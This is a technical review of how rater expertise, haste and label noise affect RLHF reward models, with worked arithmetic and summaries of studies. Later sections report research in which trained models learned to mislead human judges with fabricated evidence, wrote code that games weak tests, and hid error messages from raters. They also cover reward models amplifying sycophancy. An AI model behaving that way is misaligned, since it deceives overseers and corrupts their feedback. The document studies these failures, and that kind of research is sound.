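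A 2010 model by Yan and colleagues, described in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), does allow for different specialties. It makes each rater's accuracy depend on the item's features, with separate weights for each rater. In a simple version, the cardiologist has a baseline of 0.2, which corresponds to 55 percent accuracy. A question about hearts adds 2.74, raising accuracy to 95 percent. Another approach in the survey, by Fang and colleagues, estimates each rater's expertise separately for each topic. Daniels-Koch and Freedman apply the idea to learning from comparisons by making β depend on which two options the rater is comparing.

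Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, went further and gave each rater several characteristics, including competence and bias. In their model, each image is a point in an abstract space, and raters can differ in which dimensions they pay attention to. For AI responses, one dimension might turn out to be accuracy and another polish. On synthetic and real data, their model predicted the right labels better than the best earlier methods and could find different "schools of thought" among the raters. That would help spot a group that judges by polish. But the labels wouldn't show which school was right about warfarin, so someone who knows the drug would have to read a few of the disputed items.

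### How much overlap the estimates need

The gap between 58 and 52 percent agreement in the pharmacist example is small enough that a vendor with 100 shared items could easily miss the pharmacist, because chance typically moves each rate by about five percentage points. With 2,500 shared items, chance moves each rate by about one point. Raters who are only slightly better than chance therefore provide little evidence about each other, even though a vendor most needs to identify these raters.

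Real preference data seldom has this much overlap. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) fitted Dawid-Skene error tables to MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. The dataset has 41,844 labels from 227 raters, or about 184 per rater. If the pairs went to raters at random, any two raters would have only two or three pairs in common. The algorithm can still connect them through other raters, but each link would rest on similarly few shared pairs.

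Huang and colleagues summarized each error table as a reliability score between 0 and 1, where someone who guessed evenly among the first response, the second and a tie would score 0.33. The average was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few pairs, so a low score may reflect a lack of data more than the rater's reliability. They didn't compare the screened experts' scores with the crowd workers', which would have been a natural way to test whether the scores measure expertise.

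Scoring raters separately on each topic would leave even less data for each estimate. If MultiPref covered 20 topics equally, each rater would have about nine labels per topic. Even if the vendor knew every right answer, an estimate from nine labels would have a typical error of 13 percentage points for a rater who is right 80 percent of the time. Yan and colleagues' approach needs less data when a few features describe many items, because a rater's labels on one heart drug then also help estimate the rater's accuracy on the next.

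Some datasets, including HelpSteer2, don't identify who gave each label. Huang and colleagues therefore treated all HelpSteer2 scores in the same position in the list as if they came from one person. They argue that the positions still capture systematic differences, which is plausible, but a position may combine scores from several raters, so a vendor can't use its estimated expertise to decide whom to give medical questions.

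The scores did bring modest benefits in training. Huang and colleagues used them to infer the labels and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. With Direct Preference Optimization on MultiPref, one small model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, while another's fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1. Most results with other training methods improved. The method also set aside 29 percent of the pairs as ties, while simple averaging set aside 12 percent, so part of the benefit may come from leaving out unclear comparisons. Because an AI judge scores the benchmark, it is a weak test of whether the labels were factually better.

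*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which learns item rewards and rater reliability together. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate β for each worker, ranging from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for a guesser to −1 for one who deliberately reverses the answer. The method can compare workers who never judged the same pair, as long as the same items appear in other pairs. In a dataset of 250,249 judgments about which of two faces is older, it ordered 79.21 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01 percent for a model that treats all workers alike.

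The gain may be so small because the dataset's creators had already used gold items to remove unreliable workers. The method showed a much clearer advantage when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44 percent of the workforce. In fully simulated data, accuracy fell as the same number of comparisons was spread across more workers, so that each did fewer. Rapid hiring has the same effect on a vendor's data unless the total amount of work grows just as fast.

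### Careful labels and coin flips

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, start from effort instead of knowledge. In their model, a rater treats each item carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. If a share p of careful raters would choose response A, then:

P(label is A) = η × p + (1 − η) / 2

The usual way for the vendor to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same items, but this reveals little when the choice is close. If careful people split 60 to 40, a fully careful rater agrees with a careful expert 52 percent of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. If careful people split 95 to 5, the figures are 90.5 and 50 percent.

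Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to check on four preference datasets. On three of them, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels to make the risk of misjudging the rater reasonably low, even under generous assumptions. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that would be a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labeling. On the fourth dataset, where most choices were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

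They propose showing raters some items twice and checking whether the answers match. The expected match rate is:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater gives the same answer 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of items does so 86 percent of the time. These rates don't depend on how close the choices are. The vendor doesn't need an expert, but it has to pay for the repeated labels.

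Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated these results rather than observing raters at work. They took the values of p from the datasets or from existing preference models and assumed a range of values for δ. Their model also gives each rater a single η, so someone who is careful with tax questions and careless with medical ones gets an average of the two.

A bigger problem for judging expertise is that repeating an item catches only random carelessness. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either will give the same answer both times and appear careful. A tax lawyer who reads closely but wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will also be consistent. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest basing bonuses on checks like these, but a rater in a hurry could earn a bonus for giving the same answer twice by always choosing the longer response.

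### REALM and the outnumbered expert

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate expertise while they train a language model on multiple-choice questions or text categories. For a question with K possible answers, they assume:

P(label) = E × P(model gives this answer) + (1 − E) / K

E is the rater's expertise, from 0 for random guessing to 1. Training adjusts the model and every rater's E together. If the model fits someone's labels poorly, that person's E falls and their labels have less influence on the model. The model generalizes across similar questions, so this works even when each question has only one label, whereas majority voting and Dawid-Skene need several labels per question.

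The most relevant test used three simulated raters, one who was right 90 percent of the time and two who were right only 10 percent of the time. The researchers trained models on five sets of quiz questions, with one label per question. The largest model averaged 47.1 percent accuracy with ordinary training, 64.4 percent with REALM and 70.7 percent with the correct labels. For a medium-sized model trained on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, REALM's estimates of the three raters' expertise averaged 0.84, 0.02 and 0.02.

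Dawid-Skene failed badly in a variant where all three simulated raters labeled every question. A model trained on its labels reached 19.4 percent accuracy on OpenBookQA, compared with 43.0 percent for majority vote and 56.6 percent for REALM. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority pushed the error tables toward the wrong consensus.

The simulated raters had no common belief, but the two unreliable ones still shared a mild error. The questions have four options, so a rater who guesses is right 25 percent of the time. The paper calls these two raters near-random, but they are right only 10 percent of the time, which means they are avoiding the right answer. Because both avoid the same option, they agree with each other on 28 percent of questions but with the reliable rater on only 12 percent.

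REALM also did well with real crowd workers on three datasets. In one, workers marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, a medium-sized model trained with REALM reached 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 percent for ordinary training. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5 percent and Dawid-Skene 91.6 percent. On a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality, no method had a clear advantage.

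These labels are real, but the mix of workers is not typical. To create a wide spread of quality, the researchers chose the workers who agreed most and least with the trusted answers, 150 of each for the Wikipedia comments. The datasets cover personal attacks, toxicity, film reviews and emotions, so none of them tests whether REALM can recognize a specialist.

Preference labels could be harder for REALM for two reasons. The first is that they usually offer only two options, which makes a careful rater harder to distinguish from a guesser. On PIQA, a two-option quiz about everyday physics, REALM estimated the reliable simulated rater's expertise at only 0.28. With nine poor raters and one good one, the model's accuracy fell to 43.6 percent, which is worse than chance. With real workers, though, REALM worked well on two tasks that also had two options.

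A rater's expertise can also vary by subject, but REALM normally gives each rater only one value. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested an extended version with a separate value for each of three quiz datasets. When each rater was reliable on only one dataset, the largest model reached 61.4 percent accuracy with this version, compared with 54.9 percent with ordinary training. But all the raters in that test were simulated, and the researchers told the program which dataset each question came from. A vendor would first have to sort the questions by subject. The warfarin question is easy to place under pharmacology, but a question about suing a pharmacist could belong under medicine or law.

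### Why an outside signal is necessary

When β can be negative, as in Shejole and colleagues' method, reversing the sign of every rater's β and of every reward gap leaves the probability of each label unchanged. The model therefore fits the comparisons equally well whether the four misled raters are right or systematically wrong. Choosing between the two requires an extra assumption, usually that most raters are better than chance.

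Raters can agree on a response that contains errors, as they do in one example that Huang and colleagues present as a case where consensus makes the label trustworthy. A user asked for an explanation of uniform probability distributions, and all six raters preferred the same response. That response places the point (0.5, 0.75) at the center of a unit square and (0.1, 0.9) in the top right corner, but the center is (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) is near the top left. The raters were judging helpfulness and may have had good reasons to like the worked example, but their unanimity is no evidence that anyone checked it.

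REALM seems to avoid this problem on PIQA, where two simulated raters who were wrong 90 percent of the time outnumbered one who was right 90 percent of the time. The largest model reached 26.3 percent accuracy with ordinary training and 76.5 percent with REALM. The labels alone favored the reversed answers, so the outside signal most likely came from the language model's earlier training, in which it had learned some everyday physics that made the reliable rater's labels easier to predict.

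That signal would be less reliable for preference labels. If the model already favors long, confident responses, it will easily predict the labels of raters who share that preference, so it may score them as experts and treat the pharmacist's labels as noise. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested errors biased toward a particular wrong option, and REALM still performed well. But those errors depended on the order of the options, not on how the answers were written, so the tests don't show whether REALM would still work under a shared preference for polished writing.

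Gold items are a more direct signal, but a vendor has to give them much more weight than other items or calculate the error tables from them alone. If 50 of 10,000 items are gold and Dawid-Skene counts every item equally, the gold items lower the estimated accuracy of the four misled raters by less than 0.2 percentage points. Error tables calculated from the 50 gold items alone would put the four raters' accuracy at about 60 percent and the pharmacist's at about 90, give or take several points, provided that painkiller questions are as common among the gold items as in the rest of the work.

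## What these errors do to a reward model

Developers usually fit one reward model to all the raters' preference labels, whether or not each rater knew the subject, so what the model learns depends on how often the raters as a group chose each response. We can calculate how many errors of each kind the labels can contain before the model prefers the wrong answer.

### Random errors shrink the margin

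Suppose careful specialists choose the correct response in a share p of comparisons, and random slips then flip a share e of their labels. The correct response wins if a specialist chose it and didn't slip, or chose the wrong one and did:

observed preference = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives the lead of the correct response:

observed preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

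As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive and the correct response stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. The table assumes specialists who choose correctly 85 percent of the time. The reward gap is the difference in scores that fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. The last column shows how many times more labels the developer needs to detect a slight preference as reliably as before.

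| Labels flipped | Correct response chosen | Reward gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 1.73 | 1 |
| 10% | 78% | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 71% | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 64% | 0.58 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 57% | 0.28 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Random errors also shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, because the observed preference rate can't rise above 1 − e. With 20 percent of labels flipped (e = 0.2), a pair on which 99 percent of specialists agree loses 71 percent of its reward gap, which falls from 4.60 to 1.35. A pair on which only 55 percent agree loses 40 percent. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, but it penalizes a serious error, such as a dangerous dose, too lightly compared with a minor one, such as a clumsy sentence.

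A rater who guesses gives the opposite of a specialist's label half the time, so if a share g of raters guess, e is g/2. The coin-flip model of carelessness that Liu, Wang and colleagues use gives the same formula. Even if every rater guessed, the observed preference would only fall to 50 percent, so given enough labels, guessing alone never makes the wrong response win.

### A shared leaning can reverse the preference

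Now suppose the out-of-field raters lean toward polish instead of guessing. In this invented example, the correct response is always the less polished one, as in the warfarin item. Specialists pick it 85 percent of the time and out-of-field raters 35 percent. If out-of-field raters supply a share s of the labels, then:

pooled preference = (1 − s) × 0.85 + s × 0.35 = 0.85 − 0.5 × s

| Out-of-field share | Correct response chosen if they lean toward polish | Reward gap | Correct response chosen if they guess | Reward gap |
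|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 1.73 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.20 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 45% | −0.20 | 57% | 0.28 |

At a 30 percent share, leaning and guessing give similar results, and a developer could easily mistake one for the other. Above 70 percent, leaning makes the reward model prefer the wrong answer, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

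If specialists pick the correct response at rate a and out-of-field raters at rate b, the reward model's preference reverses once out-of-field raters supply more than (a − 0.5) / (a − b) of the labels. Haste lowers this threshold by making specialists less accurate. If b is 35 percent, a deadline that cuts a from 85 to 70 percent lowers the threshold from 70 to 57 percent. If b is at least one half, no share of out-of-field raters can reverse the preference.

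The effect depends on the share of out-of-field labels for a particular kind of question. At the vendor whose eight pharmacists can label 480 questions about medicines a day, out-of-field raters label 52 percent of these questions when the volume is 1,000 a day. The group as a whole then chooses the correct response 59 percent of the time on pairs like the warfarin item. At 1,600 a day, the vendor reaches the turning point for medicine questions, even if medicine is a small part of its business and its specialists label nearly everything else.

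A reward model can also learn to reward polish in general. Suppose the data also includes pairs where the correct response is the more polished one, and both groups pick it 85 percent of the time. Suppose too that the reward model can detect correctness and polish, and scores a response by adding a bonus for each. With specialists alone, the bonuses that fit the labels are 1.73 for correctness and 0 for polish. With 60 percent out-of-field raters they are 0.97 and 0.77, and with 80 percent they are 0.77 and 0.97. Since the bonus for polish isn't tied to pharmacology, it may carry over to questions that specialists labeled well.

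Developers often test a reward model on labels they held back from training, but this test would miss the problem. With 80 percent out-of-field raters, a reward model that always prefers the wrong response on pairs like the warfarin item will match 55 percent of the held-back labels, while one that always prefers the right response will match 45 percent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive the same algebra for a different cause. They consider what would happen if stressful working conditions, such as long exposure to disturbing material, shifted raters' preferences. If a fraction f of labels shifts by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. For example, shifting the average from 50 to 53 percent adds about 0.12 to the reward gap.

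Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish this shift from correlation between raters, which makes the average less certain but doesn't move it. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and the effect of stress is a hypothesis to test.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a different cue, agreement with the user. If raters systematically favor responses that agree with the user, a reward model can learn that agreement is good. Including users on both sides of an issue in the training data doesn't necessarily remove this shared error. The paper conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also labels the responses. For example, someone who hopes to hear that ibuprofen is fine would tend to favor the response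 that says so.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested undirected errors on two tasks, summarizing posts and replying to users. They derived preferences from a large reward model's scores, which they treated as the truth. They then corrupted a chosen share of these preferences and trained a smaller language model on the result with Direct Preference Optimization. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's.

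Below 30 percent noise, an extra 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise and did harm only at 50 percent. These results fit the arithmetic. The correct response stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, but the number of labels needed rises steeply well before that.

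Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters but its type doesn't. However, they tested only three types: random flips, mistakes that are more likely when two responses are close in quality, and mistakes caused by adding random noise to each response's score. None of these types favors a feature such as length or confidence, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shared errors.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested random labels, which is equivalent to having some raters guess. On RewardBench, a test for reward models where chance is 50 percent, accuracy was 80 percent with a quarter of the labels random, 76 percent with half, 72 percent with three quarters and 53 percent with all. Accuracy fell sooner on the benchmark's hard chat questions, to 55 percent with three quarters of the labels random, so a model can have a respectable average and still be close to chance on difficult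 items.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and trained two reward models of different sizes. The average reward gap halved with 16 percent of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. For close choices, the formula predicts that the gap halves at 25 percent. But accuracy, which developers usually watch, changed little at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels flipped.

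Wu then had the corrupted reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored their choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random picks. But the corrupted models' own scores rose as the number of responses to choose from increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. The test measures departure from the original HH-RLHF labels, which themselves contain errors.

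One of Wu's results suggests that random errors, like shared ones, can bias a reward model. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Labels flipped at that rate contain no real preference for length, so the bias must come from somewhere else, perhaps the underlying language model or chance patterns in the data. Raters who guess may therefore produce a reward model that favors long answers even though the raters don't. Real guesses may also be unbalanced, since the inconsistent raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied leaned toward lower harm scores.

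It is unclear how close real datasets come to the dangerous range. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy preferences in use at 20 to 40 percent, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39 percent of HH-RLHF as noisy. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human raters matched domain experts about 70 percent of the time and AI raters about 64 percent. Counting every mismatch as a rater error gives error rates of about 30 and 36 percent, which are probably too high because experts also make mistakes and raters can disagree because of taste.

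### When errors depend on the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested what happens when raters' reliability depends on the question by letting β vary from question to question. They trained simulated robots to walk and to balance a pole, using comparisons from four artificial teachers, each expert in one region of the task.

| Teacher for each comparison | Walking reward | Balancing reward |
|---|---|---|
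| Chosen at random | 259 | 396 |
| Best matched | 890 | 756 |

These are averages of five runs. The walking result is clear, but the balancing runs varied so much that the difference there could be due to chance.

The artificial teachers had no shared bias. Outside their region, their labels became nearly random, which in theory shrinks the margin without reversing it. The walker still lost most of its reward when matching was poor. Random errors can therefore ruin training when the number of comparisons is limited, even if unlimited labels would average them out.

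Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's region, much as neither a lawyer nor a doctor can judge the whole answer to a question about suing a pharmacist. When the researchers also favored comparisons between similar movements, which are more likely to fall within one teacher's expertise, the walking reward rose slightly, to 950, but the balancing reward fell to 580. They suspect that the algorithm learns little from comparing very similar movements.

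A vendor can't use the matching method in this early demonstration from 2022, because the researchers set the teachers' expertise themselves and gave it to the program. They describe choosing the best teacher for every question as infeasible with real people.

Wu's experiment also shows that which pairs are mislabeled can matter more than how many. When Wu flipped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40 percent of pairs. Flipping the 30 percent with the largest gaps changed its preference on only 23 percent, and flipping half of all labels at random changed it on 44 percent. If raters' errors cluster on close calls, an overall error rate will understate the harm. However, a small reward gap isn't the same as a need for expertise, since a question like the warfarin one can be hard for a tax lawyer but easy for a pharmacist.

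An ordinary reward model also doesn't show where its raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one on helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2, combining each pair's ratings into a single label. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. If a pharmacist objects to a response that four other raters like, a reward model trained this way may favor that response almost as strongly as if nobody had objected.

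### Reward models that learn style

Several recent studies show that models learn preferences from patterns in their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models it tested, which included reward models and AI judges, preferred the more structured response 89.5 percent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 percent of the time. On vague and jargon-heavy responses, their preferences conflicted with people's more than half the time.

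The study then examined the training data of widely used reward models and found that such features were unevenly distributed between the responses people chose and those they rejected. This is only a correlation, but further training on examples designed to counter the imbalance reduced the average skew by 10.6 percent, which suggests that the labels were part of the cause. The study doesn't show whether these people lacked expertise, were in a hurry or liked structured answers.

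A reward can favor style even when every label is right. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers often use the dataset's reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured. The trained model copied their length and got better at telling preferred from rejected responses, but its medical accuracy didn't improve.

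Raters in this study preferred shorter responses, the opposite of what the surface-cue hypothesis would suggest. A reward model can still use any cue as a shortcut if it separates preferred from rejected responses well enough. Here the shorter response was also the correct one, so a model that learned to judge correctness would have done equally well. If out-of-field raters choose by polish, polish predicts their labels better than correctness does, and the model should rely on style even more.

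The closest recent test against specialists' own answers is *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025). It examined MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a medical risk score from a patient's notes. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts and scripts calculated the scores. At least 27 percent of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

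The researchers had a newer AI model recompute the labels, using web search and a calculator, and kept an answer only if at least four of five runs agreed. On 50 disputed items, the new labels matched physicians' answers 74 percent of the time, and the original labels matched 20 percent of the time. They then trained the same model twice by reinforcement learning, changing only the labels. On items that physicians had labeled, the model trained on the original labels scored 38.4 percent and the one trained on the new labels scored 51.9 percent, an improvement of 13.5 points (95 percent confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6).

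This is good evidence that faulty specialist labels make a model worse by specialists' standards. It is weaker evidence about the effect of out-of-field raters, because AI models produced both the faulty and the corrected labels. The training also directly rewarded answers close to the label, without a reward model. The physicians had concentrated on items where the old and new labels differed most, so the improvement on typical items may be smaller.

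Weak labels may also harm current reward models more than they harmed older ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best labels can improve them further. A vendor that is short of pharmacists and has lawyers do their labeling could therefore make a good reward model worse, not just slow its improvement.

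### How training magnifies a small gap

Errors in a reward model matter most once a developer trains a second model against its scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for the ideal result of that training:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the starting model writes the correct and the wrong response equally often. In the invented example with 60 percent out-of-field raters, the correct response has a reward lead of 0.20, so the trained model writes it 88 percent of the time. With 80 percent out-of-field raters, the lead is −0.20, and the trained model writes the correct response 12 percent of the time. A 10-point change in the labels therefore produces a 76-point change in what the model writes. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the actual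 change would probably be smaller.

Rewards affect the trained model only through the ratio of each reward gap to λ, so if random errors have halved every gap, the developer can also halve λ and get the same model as before. But if a shared error has reversed a gap, a smaller λ makes the model choose the wrong response even more often. A larger λ limits that damage, but also the benefit of every correct label. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with undirected errors, a stronger penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

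### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The best evidence that this stage can mislead people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then judged whether responses were correct, without knowing whether each response came from before or after the training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

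The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One came from people's judgments of similar answers, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

| | Reading, judgments of answers | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
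| All judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The responses were barely more correct after training, although the judges approved them more often. False approvals rose by about 24 points in reading and 18 in programming. Carelessness doesn't explain the rise, because the judges earned more for correct answers, used the full three minutes on the reading items both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

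The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, quoted the passage selectively, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed simple tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent and was clear enough for the judge to find the mistake.

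In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. The responses became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less than before. This suggests that the earlier rise in false approvals came mainly from the gap between the reward and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The study doesn't isolate time pressure, because the researchers never varied the time limits. The limits also applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose judgments trained them. One of the reading rewards came from people who had no time limit. The programming reward didn't use human labels, although the researchers designed it to imitate how their judges tested code. They also didn't compare more and less capable judges, which they leave as a question for further work.

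Time may still have mattered. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in three minutes would require reading more than 1,200 words a minute. The judges must have relied partly on the model's argument and quotations.

The results also suggest a feedback loop, in which raters who were good enough for an early model may not be good enough for the model they helped train. When the reward was based on judgments of similar answers, the judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after training. If the developer asked the same people for the next round of labels, more than half of their judgments would be wrong, which is past the point where errors reverse a preference. This is only an inference, because the judges were approving single answers instead of comparing two.

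### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to explain why incomplete information can produce such behavior. In the model, the rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems better under that belief. Training then rewards looking good to the rater, which isn't always the same as doing well.

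In their main example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages, and the rater reads only the log. Suppose, with invented values, that a failed installation is worth −5, a failure with hidden errors −6, and skipping the installation 0. When the log contains no errors, a trusting rater might see a 20 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it skipped the step. The clean log then has an expected value of −1.2, while an honest log that shows the failure has a value of −5. With β at 1, the rater prefers the clean log 98 percent of the time, and the agent learns to hide errors. A rater who put the chance of a hidden failure at 90 percent would value the clean log at −5.4 and slightly prefer the honest one.

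A rater's suspicion can also distort the reward. In a second example, an agent can install software quietly or produce a long log that proves it succeeded. The rater would rather not read the log, but will still reward the agent for producing it if they doubt that a quiet agent did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call making results look better than they are deceptive inflation. They prove that if a rater's partial view leads training to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these behaviors, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also covers Direct Preference Optimization.

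More labels don't solve this problem, because if two outcomes look identical to the rater, no number of comparisons can show how much worse one of them is. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater could see and what the rater believed. The algorithm found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the labels didn't contain enough information, and the agent kept hiding errors.

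An out-of-field rater is in a similar position, even with the whole response on the screen. A tax lawyer may assume that a response with no warning doesn't need one. A rushed pharmacist who stops after the first paragraph literally has a partial view. Lang and colleagues mention in passing that raters who don't fully understand what they see may also miss deception. However, their proofs and simulations are about hidden events, and their artificial raters otherwise reason well, so applying the results to missing knowledge is an analogy.

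### Which links have evidence behind them

The evidence is stronger for the steps after labeling. Reward models can learn style from their training data, and optimizing an imperfect reward can make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues' experiment with a correct reward is fairly strong evidence that the imperfect reward causes this second effect. Random errors weaken a reward model, and experiments agree reasonably well with the formula for when those errors destroy it.

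The claim that out-of-field raters cause such a bias is still an inference from separate evidence that non-specialists' errors sometimes favor polished answers and that reward models learn such biases. The reversal past 70 percent follows from the assumed accuracy rates of 85 and 35 percent, which nobody has measured for real specialists and out-of-field raters on the same pairs. If out-of-field raters are right even slightly more than half the time when the more polished answer is worse, they weaken the reward model's preference without reversing it. The role of deadlines is even less certain, because none of these experiments varied how much time raters had to label the training data.

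A reward model can be flawed even when its labels are sound. Yan and colleagues built a toy example with eight prompts, eight responses and an ideal rater, and the reward model still came out wrong, partly because the comparisons covered too few of the prompt-response combinations. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't show that its raters were unqualified.

A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with specialists' labels and one with out-of-field raters' labels, and compare them on pairs where the correct answer is known and is less polished than the wrong one. None of the experiments here does this. The Nvidia dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe has no second set of labels from unqualified raters.

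MultiPref comes closer, because experts and crowd workers labeled the same pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models for a different purpose, and found that the time a rater took did not usefully indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Researchers could train a separate reward model on each group's labels with few resources, but they would need new labels to study out-of-field specialists and deadlines.

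## What recovers label quality at a given budget, and what it costs

A vendor can improve its labels by paying more raters per item, matching items to raters more carefully, having specialists settle disputes, allowing more time or using AI. It is more useful to compare these remedies by the cost of each additional correct label than by the average cost per correct label. The average is nearly always lowest with one cheap rater per item, however many labels are wrong.

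This example uses invented values for the vendor that receives 1,000 questions about medicines a day. A careful generalist is right 90 percent of the time on the 600 questions that a quick search can settle, but only 60 percent of the time on the other 400. A pharmacist is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds. A generalist's label costs $1, a pharmacist's costs $6, and sorting costs 50 cents per question. The example assumes that the sorting is perfect and errors are independent. The last column shows the results if generalists lean toward the wrong response on the 400 hard questions and get only 35 percent of them right.

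| Remedy | Daily cost | Correct labels | Cost per extra correct label | Correct labels if generalists lean the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist per question | $1,000 | 780 | – | 680 |
| Majority of three generalists | $3,000 | 842 | $32 | 696 |
| Two generalists, with a pharmacist settling disagreements | $3,800 | 900 | $23 | 796 |
| Sorting, with pharmacists labeling the 400 hard questions | $3,500 | 900 | $21 | 900 |
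| One pharmacist per question | $6,000 | 900 | $42 | 900 |

Sorting produces as many correct labels as hiring pharmacists to label everything and saves $2,500 a day. The majority vote does worst. If generalists tend toward the wrong answer, the two extra votes per question cost $2,000 and add only 16 correct labels, at about $126 each.

### More raters per item

If three independent raters are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent takes nine raters who are right 70 percent of the time, or about 40 who are right 60 percent of the time. So replacing a specialist who is right 90 percent of the time with raters who are right 60 percent of the time saves money only if each rater costs less than a fortieth as much. If raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three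 raters who are right 40 percent of the time is right 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 15 percent of the time.

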